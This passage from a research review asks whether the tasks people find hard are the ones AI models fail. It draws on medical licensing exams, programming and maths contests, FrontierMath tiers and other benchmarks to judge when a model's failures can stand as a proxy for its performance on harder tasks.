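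A model's confidence can follow human difficulty even when its correctness barely does, because it may answer two questions correctly while being 60% sure of one answer and 99% sure of the other. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, measured both confidence and correctness on two US licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. For Llama 3.1 70B on the PANCE, confidence had a rank correlation of 0.39 with difficulty for examinees, compared with only 0.14 for correctness. Across 13 models, the correlations for correctness ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 on both exams. The USMLE questions have been public since 2024, so models may have seen them in training, but results were similar on the PANCE data, which came from the exam's certifying body.

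Correctness also limits how high the correlation can go. If a model fails a share q of the questions, the rank correlation between its failures and human difficulty cannot exceed √(3q(1 − q)), even if it fails exactly the questions that people find hardest. The limit is 0.87 for a model that fails half the questions, 0.52 for one that fails 10%, and 0.38 for one that fails 5%. A correlation of 0.2 therefore counts more against the ordering premise when the model fails half the questions than when it fails 5%.

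### Questions that nearly every model gets right

Pooling many models, some of them weak, partly avoids this limit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, sit questions in medicine, English reading, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They estimated each question's model-based difficulty with the Rasch model and compared it with difficulty for students:

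| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation with student difficulty | Share that over 90% of models got right | Same share among questions hardest for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

The last column covers the third of questions that students found hardest. For 70% of these questions on the USMLE, more than 90% of the models answered correctly, and the figures imply that this share is about 78% for the other two thirds. Knowing that a medical question is among the hardest for students therefore does little to help predict whether models can answer it. On the Cambridge questions, the shares are 22% and about 42%, so student difficulty is more informative there. With correlations between 0.13 and 0.39, two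 random questions would be in the right order about 54% to 63% of the time.

Questions that were easy for students but hard for models were rare. On any exam, at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were ones that more than half of the models got wrong. Most mismatches are hard for people but easy for models, which is the kind a safety evaluator should worry about.

The USMLE result needs some caution. Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, got 71% of the medical questions right but only 23% of the SAT maths questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 78% on the USMLE, less than the small model Phi-3, though it was far ahead of Llama 2 on the other three exams. This odd ranking suggests that something besides medical knowledge affected the scores, perhaps leaked questions or the way the researchers extracted answers. The SAT labels are also coarse, with only three levels (easy, medium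 and hard).

The link between human difficulty and model success was somewhat stronger in a study of newer models on newer questions. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, used Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for 12 configurations in total. All 12 answered the same 668 of the 828 questions (81%) correctly. Across questions, the share of configurations that answered correctly had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the share of candidates who did (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45).

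Because so many questions were tied at a perfect score, the correlation could not have been much above 0.69, even if the models had failed exactly the questions that candidates failed most. In a simulation where models and candidates found the questions hard in the same order and the models were simply better by a constant amount, the correlation was 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66. The tied scores therefore explain only part of why the observed correlation is weak.

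If saturation shrinks weaker correlations in about the same proportion, the underlying correlation would be 0.40 divided by 0.63, or roughly 0.6. That is close to the rough estimate for METR's HCAST tasks alone. The true figure may be a little higher, because the models didn't see the images that some nursing and pharmacy questions refer to, and their failures on those questions don't show how hard the questions are.

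### Failures on easy and hard questions

A strong model can fail much more often on questions that people find harder and still get most of the hardest ones right. The German study platform AMBOSS sorts medical exam questions into five levels by how often its users get them right. *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures* (Kirchberger, 2026) used these levels to analyse two fast models' results on the 316 questions of a German medical exam from autumn 2024. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5 Instant's success rate fell from 98.9% to 78.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 98.9% to 81.3%. GPT-5 Instant failed about 20 times as often at the hardest level as at the easiest, and Gemini about 17 times as often.

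These results clearly support the ordering premise as a statement about averages, but they don't justify the proxy inference. GPT-5 Instant fails about one in 90 questions from the easiest level. Unless such a failure has a cause that also affects harder questions, the best estimate is still that the model will correctly answer a question from the hardest level, because it gets nearly four in five of those right. As on GPQA Diamond, the few easy questions that a strong model still fails are bad proxies.

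The models' errors on this exam also overlapped more than human difficulty can explain. Each model made 27 errors, and 16 of these were on the same questions. If the errors had been independent, the models would have shared two or three. Difficulty would raise the overlap somewhat, but only seven of the 16 shared errors were on questions from the two hardest levels.

As models improve, their accuracy drops less on harder questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, which used Japan's national medical exam, all four models did significantly better on questions that were easy for students than on difficult ones, but three still got more than 90% of the difficult ones right. *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* found no meaningful correlation between any model's answers and the students' results on an orthopaedics exam.

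*Education Research* used a small neurology exam to compare models with students on a master's course in multiple sclerosis. GPT-4o missed six of the 33 questions that at least 80% of the students got right, but correctly answered three of the five that fewer than half of the students got right. Five questions are too few to estimate a trend, but using any of the six misses as a proxy would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4o would fail those three harder questions.

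Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, found larger reversals on a physics test that wasn't public when they ran the models. The test has 21 questions about relative motion, many with hand-drawn pictures, and 267 first-year physics students had taken it. Each model answered each question 30 times. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, averaged 73% against the students' 62%. But it failed one question all 30 times because it consistently misread the drawing, though about 84% of the students got that question right. On a question about a pendulum in free fall, only about 31% of the students were right, while GPT-5.2 was right 60% of the time and two Gemini 3 models were right every time.

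Some of these failures depended on details of the test that had little effect on people. In an early English version of one question, changing the word "comoving" to "attached" raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 3% to 80%. On another question, about a fluid on a slope, using the highest reasoning level raised its success rate from 7% to 90%. In both cases, the first premise of the proxy inference, that evaluators did what they could to get a success, would have been false.

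Models can also do worst in the subject where pupils do best. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from a national test that about 900,000 Japanese pupils took in 2022. The pupils averaged 69% in Japanese, 52% in maths and 50% in science. On questions with written answers, human graders accepted 85% of GPT-5's answers in maths and 75% in science, but only about a quarter of models' answers in Japanese. The size of the reversal is uncertain because Japanese had only four such questions and the pupils' averages also include multiple-choice questions.

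### Answering a question and judging its difficulty

Many studies of exams instead test whether a model can estimate how hard a question is for students. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), for example, tests such estimates on Brazil's national secondary school exam. Test makers want these estimates because trying out new questions on real students is slow and expensive. But an accurate estimate doesn't show whether the question is hard for the model, which can rate a question as hard for students and still answer it correctly.

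On the licensing exams that Xiong and colleagues studied, a model could judge which questions were harder for people even though its own errors were only weakly related to that difficulty. They showed six of the models thousands of pairs of questions, along with the right answers, and asked which question in each pair more examinees would get wrong. Gemma 4 31B was the best judge, and the ranking built from its choices correlated with real difficulty at 0.42 and 0.44 on the two exams. Its own right and wrong answers correlated with difficulty at only 0.08 and 0.15. A safety evaluator needs to know how a model's failures relate to human difficulty, and can't learn that from Gemma's skill as a judge.

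In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate pupils of four ability levels answering school maths questions. The simulated solve rates correlated with real ones at up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. These correlations were far higher than those from asking the models directly what percentage of pupils would succeed. Models that were weaker at maths simulated pupils better, probably because stronger ones have trouble making realistic mistakes.

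The results of such simulations depend heavily on the prompt. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Gemini 3.0 Flash predicted a typical pupil's answers to 15 fraction problems that 536 real pupils had attempted. The resulting difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real ones. When the prompt also listed which of five skills each simulated pupil had mastered, the correlation rose to 0.86 or more. Because the prompt specified what the pupils couldn't do, the high correlation doesn't show what Gemini itself can't do.

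### Grade level, length and reasoning steps

Most benchmarks have no student results, so researchers often label a question as harder if it is meant for older pupils or has a longer solution. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* compares such labels with how difficult the questions are for language models. For each benchmark, it uses the Rasch model to rank the questions based on the published results of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models from a public leaderboard.

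Most of the rank correlations between labels and model-based difficulty are below 0.3 in size. The paper reports these exceptions and negative values:

| Benchmark | Label | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest maths) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH (a mix of reasoning puzzles) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
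| MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Answer length | −0.14 |
| GPQA-Extended (graduate science) | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | Answer length | −0.28 |

The exceptions make sense where the label reflects the amount of work. In a word problem, for example, each extra step is another chance to fail. But on a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU-Pro, the answer is one of the printed options, and its length probably has little to do with the work needed to find it.

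The MATH results come only from problems at the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, and such a narrow range of difficulty would weaken any correlation. That may be why the number of steps shows no link, although answer length does show one.

A question's grade level can differ from its difficulty for models. A third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth of its benchmark for models, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river is in the easiest tenth.

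Another question labelled high school but very hard for models asks how many people a polling firm must survey for a margin of error of 2.5%. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, which has to be rounded up, and the options include 1,536 and 1,537. A model could apply the formula correctly and still choose the wrong answer by rounding down. The grade label reflects when schools teach the topic, so it would be the same if 1,536 were not an option.

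Wrong answer keys don't seem to explain such cases. A check of the hardest tenth of each benchmark found no systematic problem. In GSM8K, it found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of that group. The model-based ranking is also very stable. Estimates from a random quarter of the models had a rank correlation of at least 0.998 with the full ranking, so noise in the model results can't explain the weak correlations.

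### Whether better human data would strengthen the link

Grade level and question length may be poor measures of human difficulty, since schools teach some easy topics late and a long question can be simple. If a label correlates at 0.5 with student difficulty, and student difficulty correlates at 0.4 with model-based difficulty, the label would correlate at about 0.2 with model-based difficulty. This assumes that the label's errors are unrelated to the models. The weak results for labels are therefore compatible with a moderate correlation between student and model-based difficulty.

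These results aren't good evidence of a strong correlation, though. If the true correlation were 0.8, we would observe 0.2 only if the labels had a correlation of just 0.25 with student difficulty. Some labels may be that bad. But one of the benchmarks, ARC, a set of school science questions, also has experts' difficulty ratings on a three-point scale, and those did little better than grade level.

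Student results test the objection directly because they replace the grade label with measured performance. Using them raises the correlations from near zero to about 0.3 or 0.4 on most of the larger exams, so the objection is partly right. But these correlations are still far below the 0.89 found on METR's software tasks, and correcting for measurement error wouldn't close the gap. García-Hidalgo and colleagues considered reliabilities as low as 0.90 for the candidates' solve rates and 0.80 for the models', which would raise their correlation from 0.40 to only about 0.47 after correction.

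Exams also understate the link because they cover a much narrower range of difficulty than METR's tasks. Test makers choose questions to suit a particular group of students, and most multiple-choice questions take a few minutes at most. An evaluator should therefore expect human difficulty to be a weak guide to model success when comparing two questions from the same exam. It should be more reliable when comparing an exam question with a week-long project, since the gap in difficulty is much larger, but exam results can't show how well models perform on tasks that long.

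## Contest problems and benchmarks sorted into difficulty levels

Programming and maths contests cover a wider range of difficulty than most exams. Beginners solve the easiest problems in minutes, while nearly all entrants fail to solve the hardest. Benchmarks built from these problems usually group them by difficulty, so researchers can check whether models do worse at each harder level.

### How a contest problem gets its rating

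Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, puts problems and contestants on one scale. Codeforces defines a problem's rating as the rating of a contestant who would have about a 50% chance of solving it in a typical contest. For anyone else, the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem rating − contestant rating) / 400))

A contestant rated 200 points above a problem solves it about 75% of the time, and one rated 400 points above it about 90% of the time. This is the Rasch model in different units, with 100 points changing the log-odds by 0.58. The same relationship gives a problem's rating from contest results. If 100 contestants rated 1,500 try a problem and 25 solve it, the odds against success are three to one, so the problem's rating is about 190 points above theirs, or 1,690.

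Codeforces counts only solutions submitted during a contest, so a problem's rating also reflects how people spend limited time. One problem from a team contest was rated 2,500, but a user commented that it deserved about 1,500 and was rated higher because most teams hadn't bothered to read its long description. A solver rated 1,500 would have a 0.3% chance of solving a problem rated 2,500 and a 50% chance if it were rated 1,500. A model that is given each problem separately doesn't have to choose which ones to read.

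### Programming contests

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, collected 584 problems from Codeforces and two major programming olympiads. They called problems rated up to 2,000 easy, those up to 3,000 medium and the rest hard. More than 99.9% of contestants fail the hard ones. The first results, from models without internet access or a way to run code, include these:

| Model | Model's rating | Easy | Medium | Hard |
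|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2,116 | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,992 | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 1,777 | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,442 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,006 | 28.2% | 5.6% | 0% |

All 20 models did better on easy problems than on medium ones, and none solved a hard one. METR's steep slope for the older LiveCodeBench relied on guessed times, so these results are better evidence that models do worse in harder bands. A person with o4-mini-high's rating would have less than a 1% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, so the zeros on hard problems don't point to any special weakness in the models.

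The results on medium problems are more surprising. GPT-4.1 mini, rated 1,006, solved 5.6% of the problems rated above 2,000 in this band, but the Codeforces formula gives a person with that rating at most a 0.3% chance of solving each one. The reported percentages are consistent with a band of 71 problems, which would mean the model solved four when the formula predicts fewer than one. An error in the model's rating could explain the gap only if the rating were about 500 points too low. DeepSeek R1 solved 9.9%, also well above the formula's maximum of 4% for its rating. Success therefore seems to fall less steeply with problem rating for models than for people. Time limits may be part of the reason, because weak contestants often run out of time before they reach the later problems.

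#### Problem types within a band

The type of problem also affects models' results more than people's. Zheng and colleagues had olympiad medallists label each problem by the skills it needs, then calculated a separate rating for each model on each type. Models did well on problems with a standard technique, such as dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller versions of the problem. They did badly when the solver first has to notice something about the problem. One colouring game, for example, takes only about twenty lines of code once the solver notices that a table of values repeats every 34 steps.

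o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level, which starts at 2,400, on dynamic programming, combinatorics and one family of data structures. On interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judging system, its rating was only about 1,500. These ratings imply a success rate above 90% on a dynamic programming problem rated 2,000 and about 5% on an interactive one with the same rating.

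Problems that people find harder may be easier for a model. The benchmark's interactive problems have an average rating of 2,152, and its dynamic programming problems average 2,431, which means people typically find the second type harder. But at those ratings, o4-mini-high should solve about 2% of the interactive problems and at least 45% of the dynamic programming problems. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark has only 21 interactive problems. The general pattern is similar, though. Several of the types that models handle best have high average ratings, while people find many of the puzzles that need a fresh observation comparatively easy.

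The medallists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made more errors in the idea behind the solution and fewer in the code than the people did. Its programs also often failed on the sample inputs in the problem, which a person would usually catch by running the program. An evaluator who used these failures as a proxy would partly be measuring the model's lack of access to code execution.

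Contest scores can also hide failures on individual problems. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored high enough for five bronze medals and one silver at past International Olympiads in Informatics, even though it usually failed a problem when given one attempt. The olympiad gives partial credit, so a medal doesn't require complete solutions to most problems.

By 2026, models could probably solve some problems in the hard band. *Benchmark Update* (ai-updates.pages.dev, 2026), a digest of scores from other websites, lists DeepSeek V4-Pro with a Codeforces rating of 3,206. If that figure is right, the formula gives the model an even chance of solving a problem rated about 3,200, well inside the band where every model scored zero a year earlier.

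### SWE-bench Verified by estimated fixing time

Model success has followed the order of SWE-bench Verified's four time bands in the analyses by METR and by Liu and colleagues. However, annotators put only 45 of the 500 issues above one hour, and only three of those above four hours. A model could fail all 45 and still score 91%, so a high overall score is weak evidence of success on the longest tasks. In the top band, a single success changes the success rate by 33 percentage points. An evaluator can use the bands to compare a quick fix with a half-day job, but the lowest band is too broad for ranking two quick fixes, since the contractors' times ranged from 8 to 84 minutes.

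### FrontierMath by tier

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, sorts unpublished maths problems into four tiers. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, says Tier 4 problems can take weeks. Mathematicians assigned the tiers without timing people on the problems, so the tiers are difficulty ratings.

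The gap between the tiers was clear at first and then closed:

| Models | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at each set's launch (November 2024 and July 2025) | under 2% | about 5% |
| GPT-5 (Tiers 1–3) and GPT-5 Pro (Tier 4) | 29% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5, on the corrected problems | 87% | 88% |

The launch figures come from 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. They can't be compared with each other, because Tier 4 came out eight months later, when models were stronger. In the second row, Tier 4 has the lower score even though a stronger model was tested on it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) also found that, within Tiers 1–3, models had solved more of the problems in the lower tiers.

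Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Tier 4 now has only 41 private problems, so the model failed about five, and a modest gap between the tiers could still exist. But if the gap in log-odds were as large as in the second row, the model's expected score on Tier 4 would be about 71%, and it would reach 88% by chance only about 1% of the time.

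Faulty problems don't seem to explain the change. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the original problems. By its counts, this affected about 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4, so faults should have lowered the earlier scores by similar amounts in both groups.

By September 2026, Tier 4 was saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, and Astra solved the one problem no model had solved before. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that uses Epoch AI's results, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100%. With no failures left, the tiers can't show whether human difficulty still matters.

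#### Shortcuts and failures that did not last

Models solved some Tier 4 problems by routes that the problem's author hadn't considered. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved until GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. A tier label reflects how much work the intended route takes, so it can greatly overstate the difficulty for a model that finds another route.

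Access to tools also changed which problems models could solve. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, solved 14 problems in Tiers 1–3 that no other model had solved.

In the same analysis, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on these tiers 32 times, and the share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after all 32. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems. Every attempt failed, so an evaluator could have been confident that GPT-5 would fail on those ten. Epoch AI also estimated that the models of the time would together solve less than 70% of the problems, even with repeated runs. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version.

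Expert forecasts about the hardest problems were also poor. According to 量子位, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems in the original set to remain unsolved by AI for several years, and Epoch AI once suggested on its page of sample problems that some might remain unsolved for decades. The mathematicians' difficulty tiers predicted models' success in 2025, but they were little help in predicting when models would solve the problems.

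### Security contests

Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The 2024 Cybench paper reported that models working without hints had solved only challenges that took the fastest team 11 minutes or less, while the hardest had taken almost 25 hours. Model success therefore clearly tracked human time at first, and the correlation of 0.67 that Liu and colleagues found later is still substantial. First solve time is a noisy measure, though, because it depends on how many teams entered, when they started on the challenge and whether one of them happened to know the trick. Current models also fail too few of the challenges to allow much comparison. ai-updates.pages.dev lists Claude Mythos 5 at 100% on Cybench, which would mean that it solves the longest challenges as well as the shortest. Models still fail some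 tasks on harder tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 42.4% on two benchmarks that ask a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Without human times for those tasks, the scores can't show whether the attacks it failed are also the ones that take people longest.

### Reading human difficulty from a model's activations

Models contain a good deal of information about which contest problems people find hard. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes, which predict a label from a weighted sum of these numbers. They applied the probes to activations from 60 models, taken after each model had processed a problem but before it began to answer.

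The difficulty labels for the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a series of contests for school students, were calculated from students' results using item response theory. Codeforces supplied ratings for its programming problems. The labels for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, came from language models' results. The best probes had rank correlations with the labels of 0.88 for the AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty derived from models' results.

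The probe for human difficulty never uses the model's own answers, so its result doesn't show that models fail where people do. A model that solved every AMC problem could have the same probe result. The evidence of Gemma's skill at judging medical exam questions has the same limitation.

The correlations of 0.88 and 0.58 also come from different problems. GSM8K probably covers a narrower range of difficulty than the AMC, which would lower its correlation. GSM8K's labels also pool the results of many models, so they don't measure how hard a problem is for the model being probed.

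Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed both problems by using the same AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty and measuring each model's own success rate:

| Model | Probe for human difficulty | Probe for the model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
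| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Human difficulty was again easier to read. Much of it is visible in the wording, since a simple method that used only the word counts of each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74. For example, a problem that mentions complex roots is probably harder for students than one about the price of apples, and a model can pick up on this even if it solves both easily.

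The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the probe predicted for GPT-OSS-20B also fell when the model reasoned for longer, from about 0.65 at low reasoning to about 0.45 at high reasoning. The model wrote longer solutions to problems that people find hard, even when it could reliably solve them. At every reasoning level, the probe for the model's own success predicted failures better than human difficulty did.

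Some of this divergence may come from high scores. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B only five times per problem, so its success rate could take just six values, and at high reasoning many problems were presumably tied at 100%. As with the exam questions, ties limit how high the correlation can be. The results still suggest a moderate link between human difficulty and failure on the AMC, much weaker than 0.88.

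### Olympiad problems and open problems

Contestants' scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad show how hard each of the six problems was for some of the world's best school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but failed two combinatorics problems that more contestants solved. AlphaProof searches for formal proofs that a computer can check, which may suit some kinds of problem better than others. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was also the hardest for contestants, judging by average score.

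The 2026 contest can't add to this record, because a perfect score is consistent with any ranking of the problems by difficulty. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their systems, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

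Problems that no person has solved are a level above olympiad problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists several that AI solved in 2026. In May, an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a long-standing question about when polynomial maps can be reversed.

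Problems that nobody has solved have no measured human difficulty. They have no solve time, and their solve rates are all zero, however much the problems differ in difficulty. The Codeforces formula has the same limit, because any sufficiently high rating is consistent with a problem having no solvers. Codeforces users found a problem rated 2,700 that nobody had solved during the contest. The fact that a problem is open is also weak evidence of how hard it is, since specialists may have worked on it for decades or hardly looked at it.

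Experts can still judge which open problems are harder, and researchers have begun to test models on problems chosen that way. Bloom picked, for their interest and difficulty, 68 of 652 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other AI systems solved none.

The largest set of results so far came in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new proofs from an internal model. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the full set. The 6% rate is twice Astra's rate on Bloom's selection. Bloom's problems could be harder, but the models and budgets also differed, and Astra succeeded on only two of 68 problems, so chance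 could easily explain the gap.

A problem's prominence doesn't measure its difficulty either. The 372 include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important. If OpenAI's model attempted all 500, it got results on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the others. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set of unsolved problems, which mathematicians have sorted into tiers by significance. AI's success on each tier will show how important a result it can produce, but it can't test the ordering premise unless someone also rates the problems for difficulty.

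## Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models

Easy tasks matter as much to the ordering premise as open problems, which are at the top of the difficulty scale. If a model often fails tasks that people find easy, we can infer little from its failures about how it will do on harder ones. GPT-5.2 failed 30 times in a row on a physics question that most students got right, so such tasks exist, but this example doesn't show how common they are.

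### Errors on the easiest questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a level of difficulty low enough that models stop making mistakes. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten of Meta's LLaMA models, and 12 BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. The questions came from five kinds of task:

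| Task | Example | Questions | Basis of the difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24427 and 7120 | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Turn "ngiotuq" into a word | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Find the largest city within 98 km of Altea | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | People's ratings |
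| Transforms | Extract the domain from an email address | 730 | Length of the text and how much of it has to change |

The difficulty scores reflect what people expect. The researchers surveyed people online, most of them non-experts, about how hard the questions were. For each task except science, they looked for a simple feature that closely matched these expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum. A formula converts that feature to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail, even for questions that nobody rated. The addition in the table scores 35 and the anagram 50.

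Models did worse on the questions that people expected to be harder. Zhou and colleagues describe the rank correlations between expected difficulty and correct answers as high for every task and model family, except for BLOOM on addition. They sorted each task's questions into 30 bins before calculating the correlations, which therefore reflect bin averages and don't show how much individual questions vary.

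Yet the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions. The one exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got more than 60% of the easiest questions right on any task, after correcting the science scores for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions.

A model can fail many easy questions even if its success rate has a high rank correlation with human difficulty. For example, a model whose success rate falls steadily from 80% in the easiest bin to 10% in the hardest has a perfect rank correlation, but it fails a fifth of the easiest questions. Human difficulty reliably predicts which questions a model will get right only if success drops sharply at some level of difficulty, with few failures below that level and few successes above it. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each model fit this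 pattern. Models given extra training to follow instructions answered more questions correctly than the versions without it, but fit the pattern less closely.

The easiest questions in the study weren't always easy for people. The three-letter anagram "efe" has a difficulty score of 18, meaning people expected nearly one person in five to miss it. The locality examples in the paper all score above 90, so a model's error on an obscure city is hardly a failure at something people find easy. The short additions and anagrams are better evidence of such failures.

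### What changed in later models

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that the mismatch between what people and models find hard might shrink over time, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València press release about the study. The researchers argue that the mismatch grew instead, because the newest models improved on hard tasks but not on easy ones.

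Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also posted examples from four models that were too new for the paper, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers picked these examples by hand and gave no error rates. A model that solves some hard anagrams will eventually produce a pair like this even if it fails only one easy anagram in a thousand.

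By 2025, some models made almost no errors on easy questions in particular subjects. On the German medical exam, GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 98.9% of the easiest questions correctly. This is much better than the 2024 study found, though the two studies cover different tasks and measure difficulty differently.

### Rating what a task demands

Two tasks can be equally hard for people for different reasons. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, rates each question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and the attention needed to find details in a text. The scales run from 0 to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, each step up means about a tenth as many people could answer, so roughly one person in a hundred should manage a question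 at level 3. GPT-4o used written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

The researchers then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models to estimate, from a question's ratings, the model's chance of answering correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictors gave the first a higher chance about 84% of the time. For benchmarks left out of training, the figure was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is useful for unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't come from human difficulty alone, because each predictor learns from its model's own results how much each demand matters to that model.

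A single difficulty score would not separate the reasoning a question requires from the knowledge it requires. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 59.1% on GPQA. The GPQA questions need less reasoning, but they need knowledge of science, which Zhou and colleagues found that small models tend to lack. If the model fails a GPQA question because it doesn't know some chemistry, that failure is weak evidence of how it would do on an olympiad problem that needs no chemistry.

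The scales also measure quantity separately, so a question with ten simple sums doesn't count as needing more mathematical reasoning than a question with one.

### Adding and counting

Quantity may explain part of a large gap that Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, found between adding and counting. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to make people exert effort in experiments. Each model did each task 20 times:

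| Task | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a grid of 16 that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Turn a coded string into letters with a lookup table | 94.1% |
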